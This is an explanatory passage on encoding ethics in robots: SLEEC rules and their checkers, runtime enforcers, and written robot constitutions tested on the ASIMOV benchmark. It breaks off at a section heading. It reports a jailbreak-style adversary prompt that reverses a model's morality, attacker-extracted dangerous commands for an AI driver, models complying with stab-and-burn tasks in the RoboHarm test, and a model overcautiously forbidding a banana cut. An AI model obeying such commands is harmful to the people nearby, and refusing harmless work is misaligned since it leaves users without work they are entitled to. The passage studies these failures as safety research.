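On Hooker and Kim's account, the moral reasons belong to the programmer, who must be able to justify putting a rule into the machine. This also identifies someone to hold accountable. In a later article, *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2019), Hooker and Kim argue that a fully autonomous machine would have ethics as an internal constraint rather than one imposed from outside. The two positions are compatible because the first concerns machines that merely run without constant supervision.

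One possible reply, based on Dargasz's agent, is that the machine itself can act for reasons. The fact that someone is in the water guides what the agent does and explains why it stopped delivering. If that fact were missing from its description of the scene, it would carry on across the bridge. In this limited sense it acts for a reason, and the reason is the right one. A critic can answer that a thermostat responds to temperature in much the same way and that nothing matters to either of them. The critic is probably right that the agent's actions lack moral worth, but a person in the water needs a rescuer that responds to the right facts, whether or not it deserves praise.

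Whether a machine responds to the right facts also affects what it does in situations its rules don't cover. After refusing an ambulance, the fallen woman might stop answering. If the robot has stored the reason for respecting her refusal, which is that she is able to decide for herself, it can check whether she still is and call for help if she isn't.

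## Writing rules with exceptions for a care robot

A robot can check whether the reason for respecting a refusal still holds only if somebody has written down when to check and what to do next. SLEEC rules, named for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms, are a format for writing this down. Each rule has a trigger, a response and, where needed, exception clauses. Calinescu and colleagues describe five stages for producing such rules: list the robot's capabilities, elicit the rules, check them, build them into the robot, and verify the robot. A team that gets stuck goes back to an earlier stage. If that doesn't help, the team cancels the robot. Calinescu and colleagues count this as a good outcome because nobody has to live with a machine that violates their norms.

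### From capabilities to rules

The team behind the ALMI home robot chose its cooking and emergency tasks with potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona. Their list of capabilities for these tasks contains events, such as "SmokeDetectorAlarm" and "CallEmergencySupport", and measures that the robot can look up, such as "userOccupied". "humanAssents" is on the list because of published ethical frameworks for AI, not because the task requires it. The robot could call for help without knowing whether the user wants any.

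To elicit the rules, a group that includes ethicists, lawyers, developers and users starts from a principle. They find a proxy for it, match the proxy to a capability, and then ask what the robot should do. For the fallen woman, they matched the proxy, her assent, to the robot's speech recognition, whose reliability is a separate problem. The resulting rule is the third of these:

| Rule | When | Then | Unless |
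|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | It is mealtime | Tell the user within 10 minutes | She is occupied: remind her later |
| R2 | The smoke alarm sounds | Call emergency support within 2 minutes | (no exception) |
| R3 | A person is on the floor | Call emergency support within 4 minutes | She does not assent: do not call within 4 minutes |

A rule can have several exception clauses, so the language needs an order of precedence. In a standard example from a nursing home, a robot opens the curtains when the user asks. If she is undressed, it declines and explains why, but if she is highly distressed, it opens them even if she is undressed. Calinescu and colleagues apply the last exception clause in the list whose condition is true.

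Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, translate the same pattern into ordinary logic. Write *C*₀ for the trigger, *C*₁ and *C*₂ for the conditions of the exceptions, and *O*₀, *O*₁ and *O*₂ for the matching responses:

- *C*₀ ∧ ¬*C*₁ → *O*₀
- *C*₀ ∧ *C*₁ ∧ ¬*C*₂ → *O*₁
- *C*₀ ∧ *C*₁ ∧ *C*₂ → *O*₂

Here a later exception counts only if the conditions of all the earlier ones also hold. The two readings differ when *C*₂ is true and *C*₁ is false. The difference does not affect the curtain rule, because a user who is dressed and distressed gets the curtains opened on either reading. It has a large effect on a rule about patients in pain, described below.

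### A fall and a fire

R2 and R3 can contradict each other. Calinescu and colleagues' table of rules sets the ban on calling at four minutes, but their discussion of the conflict treats it as three. The calculation here uses the table's figure and the definition of "within" from Feng, Townsend and colleagues' *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024), which includes both ends of the interval.

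Suppose the woman falls at minute 0 and does not assent. R3 forbids a call from minute 0 to minute 4. If the smoke alarm sounds at minute *s*, R2 requires a call between *s* and *s* + 2. The robot cannot obey both rules if the whole of that window lies inside the ban:

*s* ≥ 0 and *s* + 2 ≤ 4, so 0 ≤ *s* ≤ 2

If the alarm sounds at minute 3, the robot can obey both rules by waiting until the ban ends and calling before minute 5, but a fire then goes unreported for a minute.

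The alarm may also sound before the fall. If it sounds 90 seconds before, R2 lets the robot wait up to 30 seconds after the fall to call. If the robot has not yet called when she falls and refuses help, it cannot obey both R2 and the ban, because the ban covers all the time it has left.

Calinescu and colleagues suggest cutting the ban to one minute. If the alarm sounds after the fall, the robot then always has time to call, since its deadline is minute 2 at the earliest. The shorter ban doesn't help the robot that was still waiting when she fell, because its deadline comes 30 seconds after the fall, during the ban. A robot that always calls as soon as it hears the alarm would never have this problem, but R2 doesn't require an immediate call.

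The designers could instead keep the four-minute ban and add an exception for fire, but where they put it matters. Under Feng and colleagues' definitions, the robot checks a rule's conditions when the rule triggers, so a fire exception inside R3 works if the alarm is already sounding when she falls but fails if it starts a minute later. Taken strictly, the definitions would also require the robot to know her answer before asking. Calinescu and colleagues' description of the finished robot includes a more robust version, in which the smoke alarm has a higher priority than the ban.

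| Version | How long a refusal blocks a call if there is no fire | Alarm 1 minute after the fall | Alarm 90 seconds before the fall, no call yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original R3 | 4 minutes | Conflict | Conflict |
| One-minute ban | 1 minute | No conflict | Conflict |
| Fire exception, read at the fall | 4 minutes | Conflict | No conflict |
| Alarm outranks the ban at all times | 4 minutes | No conflict | No conflict |

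The last row is logically better than the others, but a rule set in which the ban outranked the alarm, and the robot let the house burn for four minutes, would be just as consistent, so the choice between the two has to be made on moral grounds. The one-minute ban gives everyone who refuses help after a fall three fewer minutes of protection, though almost none of them are in a burning house. The fire exception overrides only those who are. It also seems easier to justify to the woman herself, since a fire threatens her neighbours and she turned down an ambulance, not the fire brigade. Someone who thinks four minutes is too long to leave an injured person on the floor may still prefer the shorter ban, but that argument is about injuries and would apply even without smoke alarms.

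R2 and R3 can conflict partly because ALMI has a single event for calling emergency support, whatever the emergency. If the designers replaced it with separate events for calling an ambulance and calling the fire brigade, her refusal would block only the ambulance, and the two rules could no longer conflict.

*Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording the value and the proxy behind every rule, so that when two rules conflict, the people involved can see which values are at stake and negotiate. In its example, a network of body sensors is tracking a patient outdoors when she withdraws consent to full monitoring. One rule then requires the tracking to continue, while another forbids it. The paper separates "hard" ethics, such as safety, which is non-negotiable, from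 "soft" ethics, such as autonomy and privacy, which allows trade-offs. Under that division, the smoke alarm would override the refusal without negotiation. Anyone who thinks a competent adult's refusal should be non-negotiable will dispute the division.

### What the checkers look for

Rules written by lawyers, doctors and ethicists over several meetings will contain mistakes that none of them can see. Software can search for four kinds:

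- **Conflict:** obeying one rule means breaking another. The fall and the fire conflict only if the timing is unlucky. Other conflicts are unavoidable, as when one rule requires the robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request and another forbids it to open them for 40.
- **Redundancy:** removing a rule would change nothing. A rule to open the curtains within 30 minutes is redundant if the robot must signal as soon as it gets the request and open them within 20 minutes of signalling.
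- **Over-restrictiveness:** the rules prevent something the robot is meant to do. Suppose it must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave within 15 minutes of the call. It has to go by minute 25, so it cannot stay with the person for half an hour.
- **Insufficiency:** the rules permit something they should prevent. R1 lets the robot put off a mealtime reminder when the user is busy, and nothing in R1, R2 or R3 ever obliges it to give the reminder.

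Calinescu and colleagues recommend two complementary tools. SLEEC-TK translates the rules into a formal language in which time passes in ticks, and compares them in pairs to find conflicts and redundancies. LEGOS-SLEEC translates the whole set into logic and can find all four kinds of mistake. Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues describe its current form in *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025). Before the tool can check for over-restrictiveness and insufficiency, people must specify what the robot has to be able to do and what it must never do, so it cannot discover a danger that nobody has thought of.

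R3 is too restrictive because it treats an unconscious woman like one who has refused. Calinescu and colleagues' revised version, R3′, adds a measure called "userResponsive" and applies the ban only to someone who is responsive and does not assent. The team must then revisit the list of capabilities, because the robot now has to be able to ask "Are you okay?" and recognise whether it gets a reply.

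R3′ still doesn't cover a woman who refuses help and faints two minutes later. She was responsive when the robot found her, so the exception applied and replaced the duty to call. The ban on calling ends after one minute, but the rule doesn't then require a call. A further rule, triggered when a person on the floor stops responding, would fill the gap. LEGOS-SLEEC could confirm the gap once somebody had described the case.

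Feng and colleagues had eight people, some technical and some not, write 233 rules across nine case studies. They report 62 issues in the rules, while Kolyakov and colleagues report only 40 for the same number of rules. Either count is high enough to justify checking. Users also have to understand the diagnosis, and an early version of LEGOS-SLEEC listed every measure at every moment, including irrelevant ones. When Kolyakov and colleagues removed the irrelevant measures, a philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer all resolved problems faster, although the new version also had autocomplete. SLEEC-TK's underlying checker reports problems as strings of events and clock ticks, and *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) presents a language-model assistant to help people interpret them.

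The checkers also don't take the meaning of words into account. If a robot must both mute its notifications and send the user a warning when its battery is low, the two requirements conflict. The software reports no conflict because it treats "MuteNotifications" and "SendUserWarning" as unrelated symbols. In *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 which capabilities contradict, imply or precede one another, and it identified this contradiction. Because language models make mistakes, a logical filter removes inconsistent suggestions and people review the rest before the checker uses them.

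### Enforcing rules on a working robot

Calinescu and colleagues build the finished rules into the robot in two ways. Its training data include labelled examples of obeying and breaking the rules, and guardrails constrain its actions once it is in use. Even a careful team can lose part of a rule at this step. Calinescu and colleagues describe the guardrail for R3′ as preventing a call unless the person assents, except in higher-priority cases such as fire. An engineer who worked from that description instead of the rule would build a robot that again refuses to call for an unconscious woman.

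The idea of a separate component that can veto a robot's actions is older than SLEEC rules. In the late 2000s, the American roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an "ethical governor" for armed military robots. It stood between the weapons and the software that chose actions, and blocked lethal force that would break constraints taken from the laws of war or cause disproportionate harm to civilians. A care robot needs more than a veto, because a component that could only block actions would not help a woman lying on the floor while her robot fetched pasta.

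De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, built an enforcer called SLEEC@run.time that can also give orders. It runs in a loop alongside the robot's own software:

1. A monitor turns sensor readings into the conditions that the rules mention. For example, it classes a room as too warm at 26 °C.
2. The enforcer runs the rules on those conditions and works out which obligations apply.
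3. An executor translates the obligations into tasks, and the robot carries these out ahead of whatever it had planned.

The rules are in a separate file, so the operators can replace them without rewriting the robot's other software or switching it off.

The test scenario is a rehabilitation centre where a humanoid robot helps patients with diabetes to exercise and keep to a diet. The robot has nine rules, and De Sanctis and colleagues label every clause with the principles it serves and those it sacrifices. Refusing a patient food between meals, for instance, protects her from harm but sacrifices her dignity and autonomy. If her glucose is low, the robot instead gives her an approved snack and informs the nurse.

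Their main example is a rule for exercise sessions. If the patient is not exercising, the robot waits one minute and shows the next exercise. Three exceptions follow, in this order:

1. If the patient did fewer repetitions than expected, encourage them.
2. If the robot has already encouraged them, ask on its screen how they would like to continue.
3. If the exercises have caused physical problems, suspend the session and alert the nurse.

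SLEEC@run.time follows Troquard and colleagues' reading, in which a later exception applies only if all the earlier conditions are also true. So the robot encourages a patient the first time she stops early because her knee hurts. If she instead finishes every repetition and then reports the same pain, the robot gives her the next exercise a minute later, because the first exception does not apply and the third depends on it. In Calinescu and colleagues' reading, the last exception whose condition is true decides, so the robot would call the nurse in both cases.

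De Sanctis and colleagues chose the order so that the robot would not interrupt a session just because a patient lacked motivation, and they leave severe problems to the robot's ordinary software. That is a reasonable defence when a patient stops early, but it doesn't cover a patient who has finished. The mealtime rule has a similar flaw. As written, its final exception has the robot alert the nurse to a risk of hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low blood sugar, only if the patient is in REM sleep. A patient who is awake and at the same risk gets a reminder to eat.

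Four academics reviewed the rules in interviews and improved several. For example, they had the robot ask about the door when a patient wants privacy but the room is too warm, and they added a rule for patients who complain of being tired. They disagreed about whether withholding a patient's data from unauthorised people serves her autonomy or only obeys the law. All four worked in computing and had published on SLEEC rules, and a nurse or a patient might have been quicker to ask what happens to someone who finishes the set in pain.

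De Sanctis and colleagues then ran 750 test cases, feeding the system randomly chosen conditions in place of real perception. The enforcer produced the expected obligation in all 750. This is strong evidence that they programmed the rules correctly. But they derived the expected answers from the same rules, read the same way, so a case where the robot shows the next exercise to a patient in pain counts as a pass.

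The enforcer was fast enough, adding 76 milliseconds on average and never more than 104. With artificially large rule sets, evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but it was only about 3 milliseconds for a set about the size of the nine rules. De Sanctis and colleagues also demonstrated the exercise rule on a real humanoid robot, ARI, but have not yet implemented time limits on it. Waiting one minute between exercises, or alerting a nurse if a patient has not woken within five minutes, so far works only in the model.

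### A governor that learns

Enforcers like this one depend on people writing the rules. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, instead trained a small language model on everyday descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, and used it to supervise a simulated robot arm. The governor reads a description of the arm's next task and estimates the probability *p* that the task is unsafe. It then calculates a risk score:

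risk = 0.6*p* + 0.2 × uncertainty + 0.2 × variance

Uncertainty is one minus the probability of the more likely verdict, and variance measures how far apart the two verdicts' probabilities are. If the score reaches a threshold, the arm abandons the task and moves to a safe position.

The last two terms work against each other. With only two verdicts, variance is zero when the model assigns them equal probability and highest when it assigns all the probability to one. The formula therefore adds a little risk to a task that the model classifies as safe with certainty.

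The larger problem is accuracy. The model classified about 73 per cent of 2,782 validation descriptions correctly. It missed 419 of the 1,285 unacceptable cases, or about one in three, and wrongly flagged 324 of the 1,497 acceptable ones. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut describe the governor as a conservative safety filter, but a conservative filter would make most of its mistakes by flagging acceptable tasks. The governor also assesses only the wording of the task, so it can't distinguish putting a knife on an empty table from putting it where somebody's hand is if the instruction in both cases is "Put the knife on the table".

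With a written rule, an engineer could at least find out why the governor allowed a dangerous task. A learned model can respond to descriptions that no rule-writer anticipated, but at this error rate it could only supplement explicit rules and ordinary collision sensors.

### Rules for matters of degree

SLEEC rules need yes-or-no conditions, but many conditions people care about are matters of degree. In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) return to the nursing-home curtain example and ask how a robot should decide whether somebody is "dressed" or "highly distressed". They use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can have any degree of truth from 0 to 1.

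To define "dressed", the user gives each type of garment a value and sets a threshold, such as 0.8. A top might count 0.4 and trousers 0.5, which total 0.9 and make her dressed, while a sock at 0.12 and a hat at 0.11 total only 0.23. Only the highest value within each type counts, so extra socks don't raise the total. This lets the user decide what privacy means to her instead of relying on a designer's single definition.

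Distress is harder. The robot takes the user's age, blood pressure, heart rate and temperature, and works out how well each fits labels such as "medium" or "high". Rules then combine these labels into a level of distress, with low worth 0.2, medium 0.5 and high 0.8. Each rule *i* has a weight *w*ᵢ equal to its worst-fitting input, and the final score is a weighted average of the rules' levels *D*ᵢ:

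*D* = Σ *w*ᵢ*D*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ

In Assadi and Inverardi's example, the score is 0.635, which is above their cut-off of 0.6 for high distress, so the robot opens the curtains even though the user is undressed.

They justify the cut-off by arguing that "high" dominates above 0.6. But under their formula, if only the medium and high rules apply, high distress dominates only above 0.65. At a score of 0.635, the medium rules have 55 per cent of the weight and the high rules 45 per cent, since 0.55 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.635. With a cut-off of 0.65, the curtains would stay closed.

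The calculation makes the boundary more informative but doesn't remove it. The robot protects the privacy of a user who scores 0.59 but opens the curtains for one who scores 0.61, and someone has to justify that cutoff. Near the boundary, a robot with a graded score could choose an intermediate response, such as opening the curtains a little or asking the user again. Assadi and Inverardi's version has only the two responses, and they have not tried it on a robot.

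### What a proof covers

The last of the five stages is to verify that the robot obeys its rules. Testing can only sample situations, because even twenty yes-or-no conditions give more than a million combinations. Formal verification uses mathematics to check every situation that a model of the robot allows, but it can be slow. Troquard and colleagues prove that working out whether a set of SLEEC rules implies a given obligation is coNP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Applying the rules to one situation whose facts the robot already knows is much easier, so an enforcer can do it in milliseconds.

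Calinescu and colleagues illustrate verification with a faulty design for ALMI, in which the engineers have accidentally made the robot finish its current task before responding to an emergency. The software compares a model of this design with R3 and returns a counterexample. The robot is fetching ingredients when the user falls. It abandons the task three minutes later, then takes two more minutes to confirm that she assents and call for help. The total is five minutes, and R3 allows four. No single component has failed, and a tester who simulated falls only while the robot was idle would have missed the problem.

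If the software finds no counterexample, the team has proved that the modelled robot obeys its rules in every situation the model can represent. Other tools can generate the robot's code from the verified model, which makes the code less likely to differ from the model. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut, citing a 2015 study by Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, note that verification also works for robots that predict consequences. For those robots, the proof concerns whether the robot chooses correctly given its predictions.

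Every such proof assumes that the robot's inputs are accurate. If the robot mistakes the woman on the floor for a rug, "HumanOnFloor" never occurs, R3 never triggers, and the robot complies with R3 by doing nothing. The proofs also don't test whether the rules are good. A proof that the robot follows the original R3 would guarantee that it would not call for help during the first four minutes, even if the woman was unconscious.

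## Written constitutions for robots run by AI models

The ALMI robot needed an extra predicate to distinguish a woman who had fainted from one who had refused help. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, can do without it. Engineers can give the model a camera image, a record of what the woman said and the rule "Call for help if someone has fallen, unless they refuse it". The model can then work out whether the exception applies to a woman lying silent with her eyes closed.

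A robot constitution is a list of rules that engineers put in an AI model's prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, contrast this approach with the situation in 2009, when roboticists explained that they could not build Asimov's laws into robots because the laws "are in English – how the heck do you program that?" The name comes from Constitutional AI, a training method in which a language model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles.

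### AutoRT's nine rules

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tried a hand-written constitution on a fleet of one-armed robots on wheels. Over seven months, the robots made 77,000 attempts at tasks in four office buildings to collect training data. Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024), in *AutoRT*, describe how each robot chose its tasks. A vision-language model described the scene, a language model proposed tasks, and a language model then accepted or rejected each proposal. The prompts for proposing and for filtering both contained the constitution, which had four parts:

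- Foundational rules: do not injure a human; protect yourself unless that conflicts with the ban on injury; obey humans unless that conflicts with either.
- Safety rules: attempt no task involving people, animals or other living things; do not touch sharp objects; do not touch electrical objects.
- Embodiment rules: lift nothing heavier than a book; attempt nothing that needs two arms.
- Guidance: follow the human command, if there is one.

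Ahn and colleagues made two changes to Asimov's laws. They dropped the clause about harm through inaction, because their robots had limited agency. They also ranked self-protection above obedience, because people might ask for tasks that would endanger the robots. These changes suit a machine that picks up crisp packets in an office. This constitution would give a robot beside the fallen woman no duty to help her, and would forbid any task that involved her.

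The filter made a modest difference in ordinary use. Ahn and colleagues checked 259 proposed tasks and judged 31 of them unsafe or unfeasible. The filter rejected 17 of the 31, along with 28 acceptable tasks, so acceptable tasks rose from 88 per cent of those proposed to 93 per cent of those that passed. The 14 it missed were all meant for human operators controlling the robot remotely, who refused them.

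The constitution mattered more when Ahn and colleagues set up scenes with people, sharp objects and lifelike toy animals. Without it, only 18 per cent of the proposed tasks were acceptable. The figure rose to 70 per cent with the constitution in the proposing prompt, and to 83 per cent with it in both prompts. When the researchers told the model to suggest harmful tasks, such as poking someone with a pen, the filter rejected 34 of 36 unsafe ones. The filter caught only about two-thirds of the unsafe tasks proposed by a model with the constitution, probably because these were less blatant.

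Ahn and colleagues concede that a prompt cannot guarantee that a robot will obey it, so their robots also stopped if the force on a joint passed a limit, and each had an emergency stop button. Staff removed dangerous objects in advance and kept the robots in sight.

### From risky scenes to rules

Nine rules cannot cover everything that might go wrong in a kitchen. Sermanet and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, had AI models write the rules instead:

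1. Make an ordinary scene risky. They took frames from videos of robots and people doing everyday tasks. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a vision-language model, suggested a dangerous addition, such as a small child beside the robot or a chainsaw on the table, and an image generator added it.
2. Write contexts and instructions. Gemini invented several situations for each image, with desirable, neutral and undesirable instructions for each. Cutting off a table leg with the chainsaw may be desirable for a robot demolishing a wooden structure, but not for a robot butler clearing the dinner table.
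3. Derive rules. Gemini also wrote rules to prevent the undesirable acts, such as "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".
4. Assemble a constitution. The simplest method is to pick rules at random. Another is "auto-merge", which goes through the list and adds a rule only if the constitution does not already cover it and it creates no ethical conflict.
5. Check an instruction. The model receives the constitution, an image, a context and an instruction, and answers whether the instruction violates the constitution.

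In one check, a robot chef received an instruction to leave the kitchen with the stove on. Gemini answered that this broke the constitution because it was a fire hazard. It then proposed replacing the instruction with one to turn off the stove before leaving, and cited the rule about hazards involving fire or electricity.

Sermanet and colleagues also used reports of 338,265 injuries treated in American emergency departments in 2023. Gemini expanded these terse reports, such as one about a man who stepped on a nail, into scenes with safe and unsafe actions. The scenes supplied test questions, while the rules in the robot constitutions came only from the images. One short constitution still raised Gemini's agreement with human judgements on the injury questions from 89.7 to 94.7 per cent. This suggests that rules drawn from pictures of homes and offices can also help with other hazards, but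 people had labelled only 163 of the injury items, so the gain amounts to about eight answers.

### Amending a rule automatically

Any rule will have exceptions that its writer missed. Sermanet and colleagues therefore had a language model invent a situation in which following a rule gives a bad result, add an amendment to deal with it, and repeat. They illustrate this with Asimov's First Law:

- Before: a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. A robot surgeon may refuse to perform a life-saving operation, because cutting the patient open is an injury.
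- After: the law gains an "unless" clause that replaces the absolute ban with the aim of minimising harm. The surgeon may operate.

The original law has a bigger problem than the example suggests, because the surgeon also breaks it by letting the patient die. The amendment resolves this, and it looks like an exception clause in a SLEEC rule. But a SLEEC exception depends on a condition that the robot can check, whereas the amendment requires the robot to compare consequences. It also turns a prohibition into something close to consequentialism. Read literally, an aim of minimising harm would permit the robot to push the fat man off the bridge to save five people. The editing routine has therefore changed the moral theory behind the rule without anyone having to decide on that change.

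### What the scores measure

Sermanet and colleagues tested constitutions on the ASIMOV benchmark, a collection of safety questions made largely by the process above. The validation set contains 310 contexts or images and 2,273 instructions. People labelled 1,140 of the instructions. A constitution's score is the percentage of the model's answers that match those labels.

Each constitution has two scores. In normal mode, the model judges whether an instruction violates the constitution. Adversary mode uses the same task but adds to the prompt a statement that the model's sense of good and bad is reversed, and an instruction to follow the constitution strictly anyway. The main figures are averages of the two scores.

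| Constitution | Characters | Normal | Adversary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Three Laws, amended ten times | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| Nine principles from the AI company Anthropic | 559 | 86.4% | 69.8% | 78.1% |
| "Good Person", amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 32 rules from images | 2,990 | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
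| 32 rules from images, amended five times | 33,776 | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| 32 rules from science fiction, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 rules from images, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The top score, 84.3 per cent, is far above the 58.6 per cent for a model with no constitution. Most of that gap comes from adversary mode, where the comparison is unfair to the model without a constitution. That model has only its own judgement to rely on, and the prompt tells it to reverse that judgement, so its low score largely shows that it followed the prompt. In normal mode the gain is about four percentage points. Sermanet and colleagues also compared 339 constitutions, so the top score is probably due partly to luck.

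The 32 rules derived from images scored 68.7 per cent before amendment and 80.6 per cent after it. In normal mode, the unamended rules scored 79.1 per cent, below the 83.6 per cent scored with no rules. Amendment also improved the score of Anthropic's nine principles, but it lowered the score of the Three Laws, including the one that Sermanet and colleagues use as their example.

The advantage of generated constitutions over human-written ones also depends on amendment. The auto-merged sets of 32, 64 and 128 rules from images all scored below the Three Laws until Gemini amended them. Auto-merging may not have helped, since 128 rules picked at random averaged 77.9 per cent and 128 auto-merged rules averaged 74.5 per cent. The sets of 64 and 128 rules from science fiction scored above the Three Laws even without amendment.

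Short constitutions score well as long as the model is well-behaved. "Do no harm" scored 86.3 per cent in normal mode, but it contains so little information that the model must be supplying nearly all the judgement. Longer constitutions tend to score better in adversary mode. Sermanet and colleagues suggest that specific rules depend less on the model's own judgement of good and bad. A model that reverses right and wrong can still detect whether a robot has left a fenced area.

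This gives designers a reason to prefer detailed rules, but the highest-scoring constitution has nearly 300,000 characters, about as many as a short novel. Few people would read it closely, and a robot that had to process it before every action would be slow. The 32 rules from science fiction score two points lower but are a twenty-fourth as long, so they seem much more practical.

### Moral theory behind the examples

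Sermanet and colleagues did not need to choose a moral theory before generating rules. Gemini supplied the undesirable acts, and people voted on whether the instructions in the validation set were desirable. This works well when moral theories agree. For example, a utilitarian, a Kantian and a defender of the doctrine of double effect would all forbid a robot to swing a chainsaw around a dining room.

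Most of the benchmark's human labels concern hazards of this kind. About five in six are for the edited images and injury scenes, and only 35 are for the automatically generated dilemmas. A high score is therefore decent evidence that a model recognises ordinary dangers, but weak evidence of what it would do when respectable moral theories conflict. LaCroix's objection to the Moral Machine also applies, since the score measures agreement with voters' opinions. Sermanet and colleagues largely accept this. They call desirability subjective and want each organisation that deploys a constitution to collect votes from the people it will affect.

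Moral theory is hard to avoid when rules conflict. One of the constitutions generated from images requires a robot always to prioritise human safety and well-being, to seek assistance when a situation becomes unsafe, and to obtain consent before any action. In the case of the fallen woman, the rule about assistance favours calling an ambulance and the rule about consent favours waiting. The priority for well-being resolves the conflict only if someone has decided whether her well-being includes having her refusal respected. Utilitarians and deontologists have long disagreed about that question, and here a model would resolve it within seconds, perhaps with no indication in its output that the question was open.

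Reviewers also need moral theory to notice how a constitution has changed. Sermanet and colleagues warn that a goal such as maximising the benefit to humanity can score well and still justify needless harm to individuals. Voters who judge one household scene at a time may never see a case that reveals this problem.

Plain-language rules offer a new way to apply virtue ethics, because a language model can use the phrase "what a good person would do" as written. The two-line "Good Person" constitution, once amended, had the highest normal-mode score in the table. Its score fell to 61.3 per cent in adversary mode, as one would expect of a rule that depends so heavily on how the model interprets "good".

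### Coverage without guarantees

A written constitution covers situations for which nobody has defined a predicate, but the model interprets the rules anew each time. Nobody can prove how it will interpret the word "fragile", whereas a SLEEC enforcer always derives the same obligation from the same facts.

Sermanet and colleagues had Gemini watch live video calls and judge users' instructions against a generated constitution. It allowed a user to cut a banana with a knife, estimating a zero per cent chance that this broke a rule. When a hand lay on the board instead of the banana, the estimate was 92 per cent, and the model cited a rule against harming living things. On another occasion, it forbade cutting a banana because bananas are fragile. It also forbade cutting an egg, on the grounds that an egg is a living thing. The researchers consider the ruling against cutting the banana a failure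 of common sense, but the egg ruling a moral judgement on which people differ.

They respond to worries about such mistakes by saying that people can read and change the rules. One generated rule was "I should avoid touching door handles without adult supervision". This would severely limit a robot butler, so its owner could delete the rule, but a hospital might want to keep it. A shared constitution also gives a common standard to different models, including small, fast ones that may lack the relevant knowledge. The model cites the rule it applied, so a user can see which rule to dispute.

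This reply is partly right, because an owner can remove a bad rule from a written constitution by deleting a sentence, which isn't possible when the rule is in a neural network's weights. But the owner can't tell from reading a rule how the model will apply it, or be sure what else will change if the rule is deleted. The reply is also strongest for short constitutions, and the top-scoring one is the hardest to inspect. Sermanet and colleagues say that their constitutions are for research and not for uses that require safety guarantees.

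### Rules as one layer among several

Sermanet and colleagues propose putting the constitution in a separate "safety brain" that would check the main model's instructions before the robot's body carried them out. Somebody who tricked the main model would still have to get past this check. They tried the check on seven dangerous commands that attackers had extracted from an AI driver, such as hitting a pedestrian, but did not build the whole system.

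With some constitutions, the checker caught all seven dangerous commands. Gemini also caught all seven without a constitution when its prompt told it to reason first and to ignore claims that the situation was not real. The test included no safe commands, so a checker that rejected everything would also have had a perfect score.

Google DeepMind's later robots use two models, which the company's robotics team describes in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025). A reasoning model plans the task and passes short instructions to an action model, which turns them into movements. The reasoning model receives written rules as safety instructions. In one example, the robot may lift up to 10 kg with one arm, must use both arms for anything from 10 to 20 kg, and may not lift anything heavier. AutoRT's rules set the limit at the weight of a book. The team combines reasoning about such rules with controls on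 what the robot says, low-level systems such as collision avoidance, and industrial safety standards. It also released a harder benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0.

*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a reasoning model that follows safety constraints better than its predecessors and can stop the robot when someone comes too close. A new test, ASIMOV-Agentic, measures whether the model refuses unsafe tool calls and asks for human help when it is uncertain. The company's newest action model, introduced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026), came out in November 2026, and safety is again among its advertised improvements.

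Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, in which a hazard gets through only where the holes line up. The layers protect better if they fail independently. If two layers each miss one hazard in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, one hazard in a hundred gets past both, but the figure rises to one in ten if both miss the same hazards, such as a child the same model has overlooked. The constitution and the feature that stops work when people come near share this weakness if both use the same model to identify what is in the room. Google DeepMind states that the stopping feature is not a guaranteed safety-rated system.

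RoboHarm, a test from September 2026, suggests that designers should not rely heavily on a model's willingness to refuse. Researchers gave three AI systems, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, control of real two-armed robots and told them to carry out five hazardous tasks. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports only 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them from one model refusing one task. If the trials were evenly divided, that model refused the task every time, so its refusals were consistent but narrow. The trials tested whether models would refuse rather than how well they apply a constitution, but a constitution depends on the same kind of model to apply it.

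Popular AI concludes that the machine itself needs hard limits. AutoRT's force limit, for example, worked whether or not the language model had understood the task. But such limits cannot replace the written rules. A robot can put a soft toy on a hot stove, one of the hazards that Sermanet and colleagues want robots to recognise, without hitting anything or straining a joint.

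## What a robot can and cannot tell about its situation

A robot may have a rule against putting soft toys on hot stoves and still start a fire if its software classifies a hot stove as cold. Every theory, rule and constitution described so far is applied to the robot's description of the world. When that description is wrong, even a sound theory gives a wrong answer, and nothing in the theory reveals the mistake.

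A machine also has to recognise a dilemma before it can reason about one, a problem that Bonnemains and colleagues set aside. They give their drone its dilemma as four facts with definite values, but a care robot would have to recognise one from images and sound.

### From an image to "she refuses"

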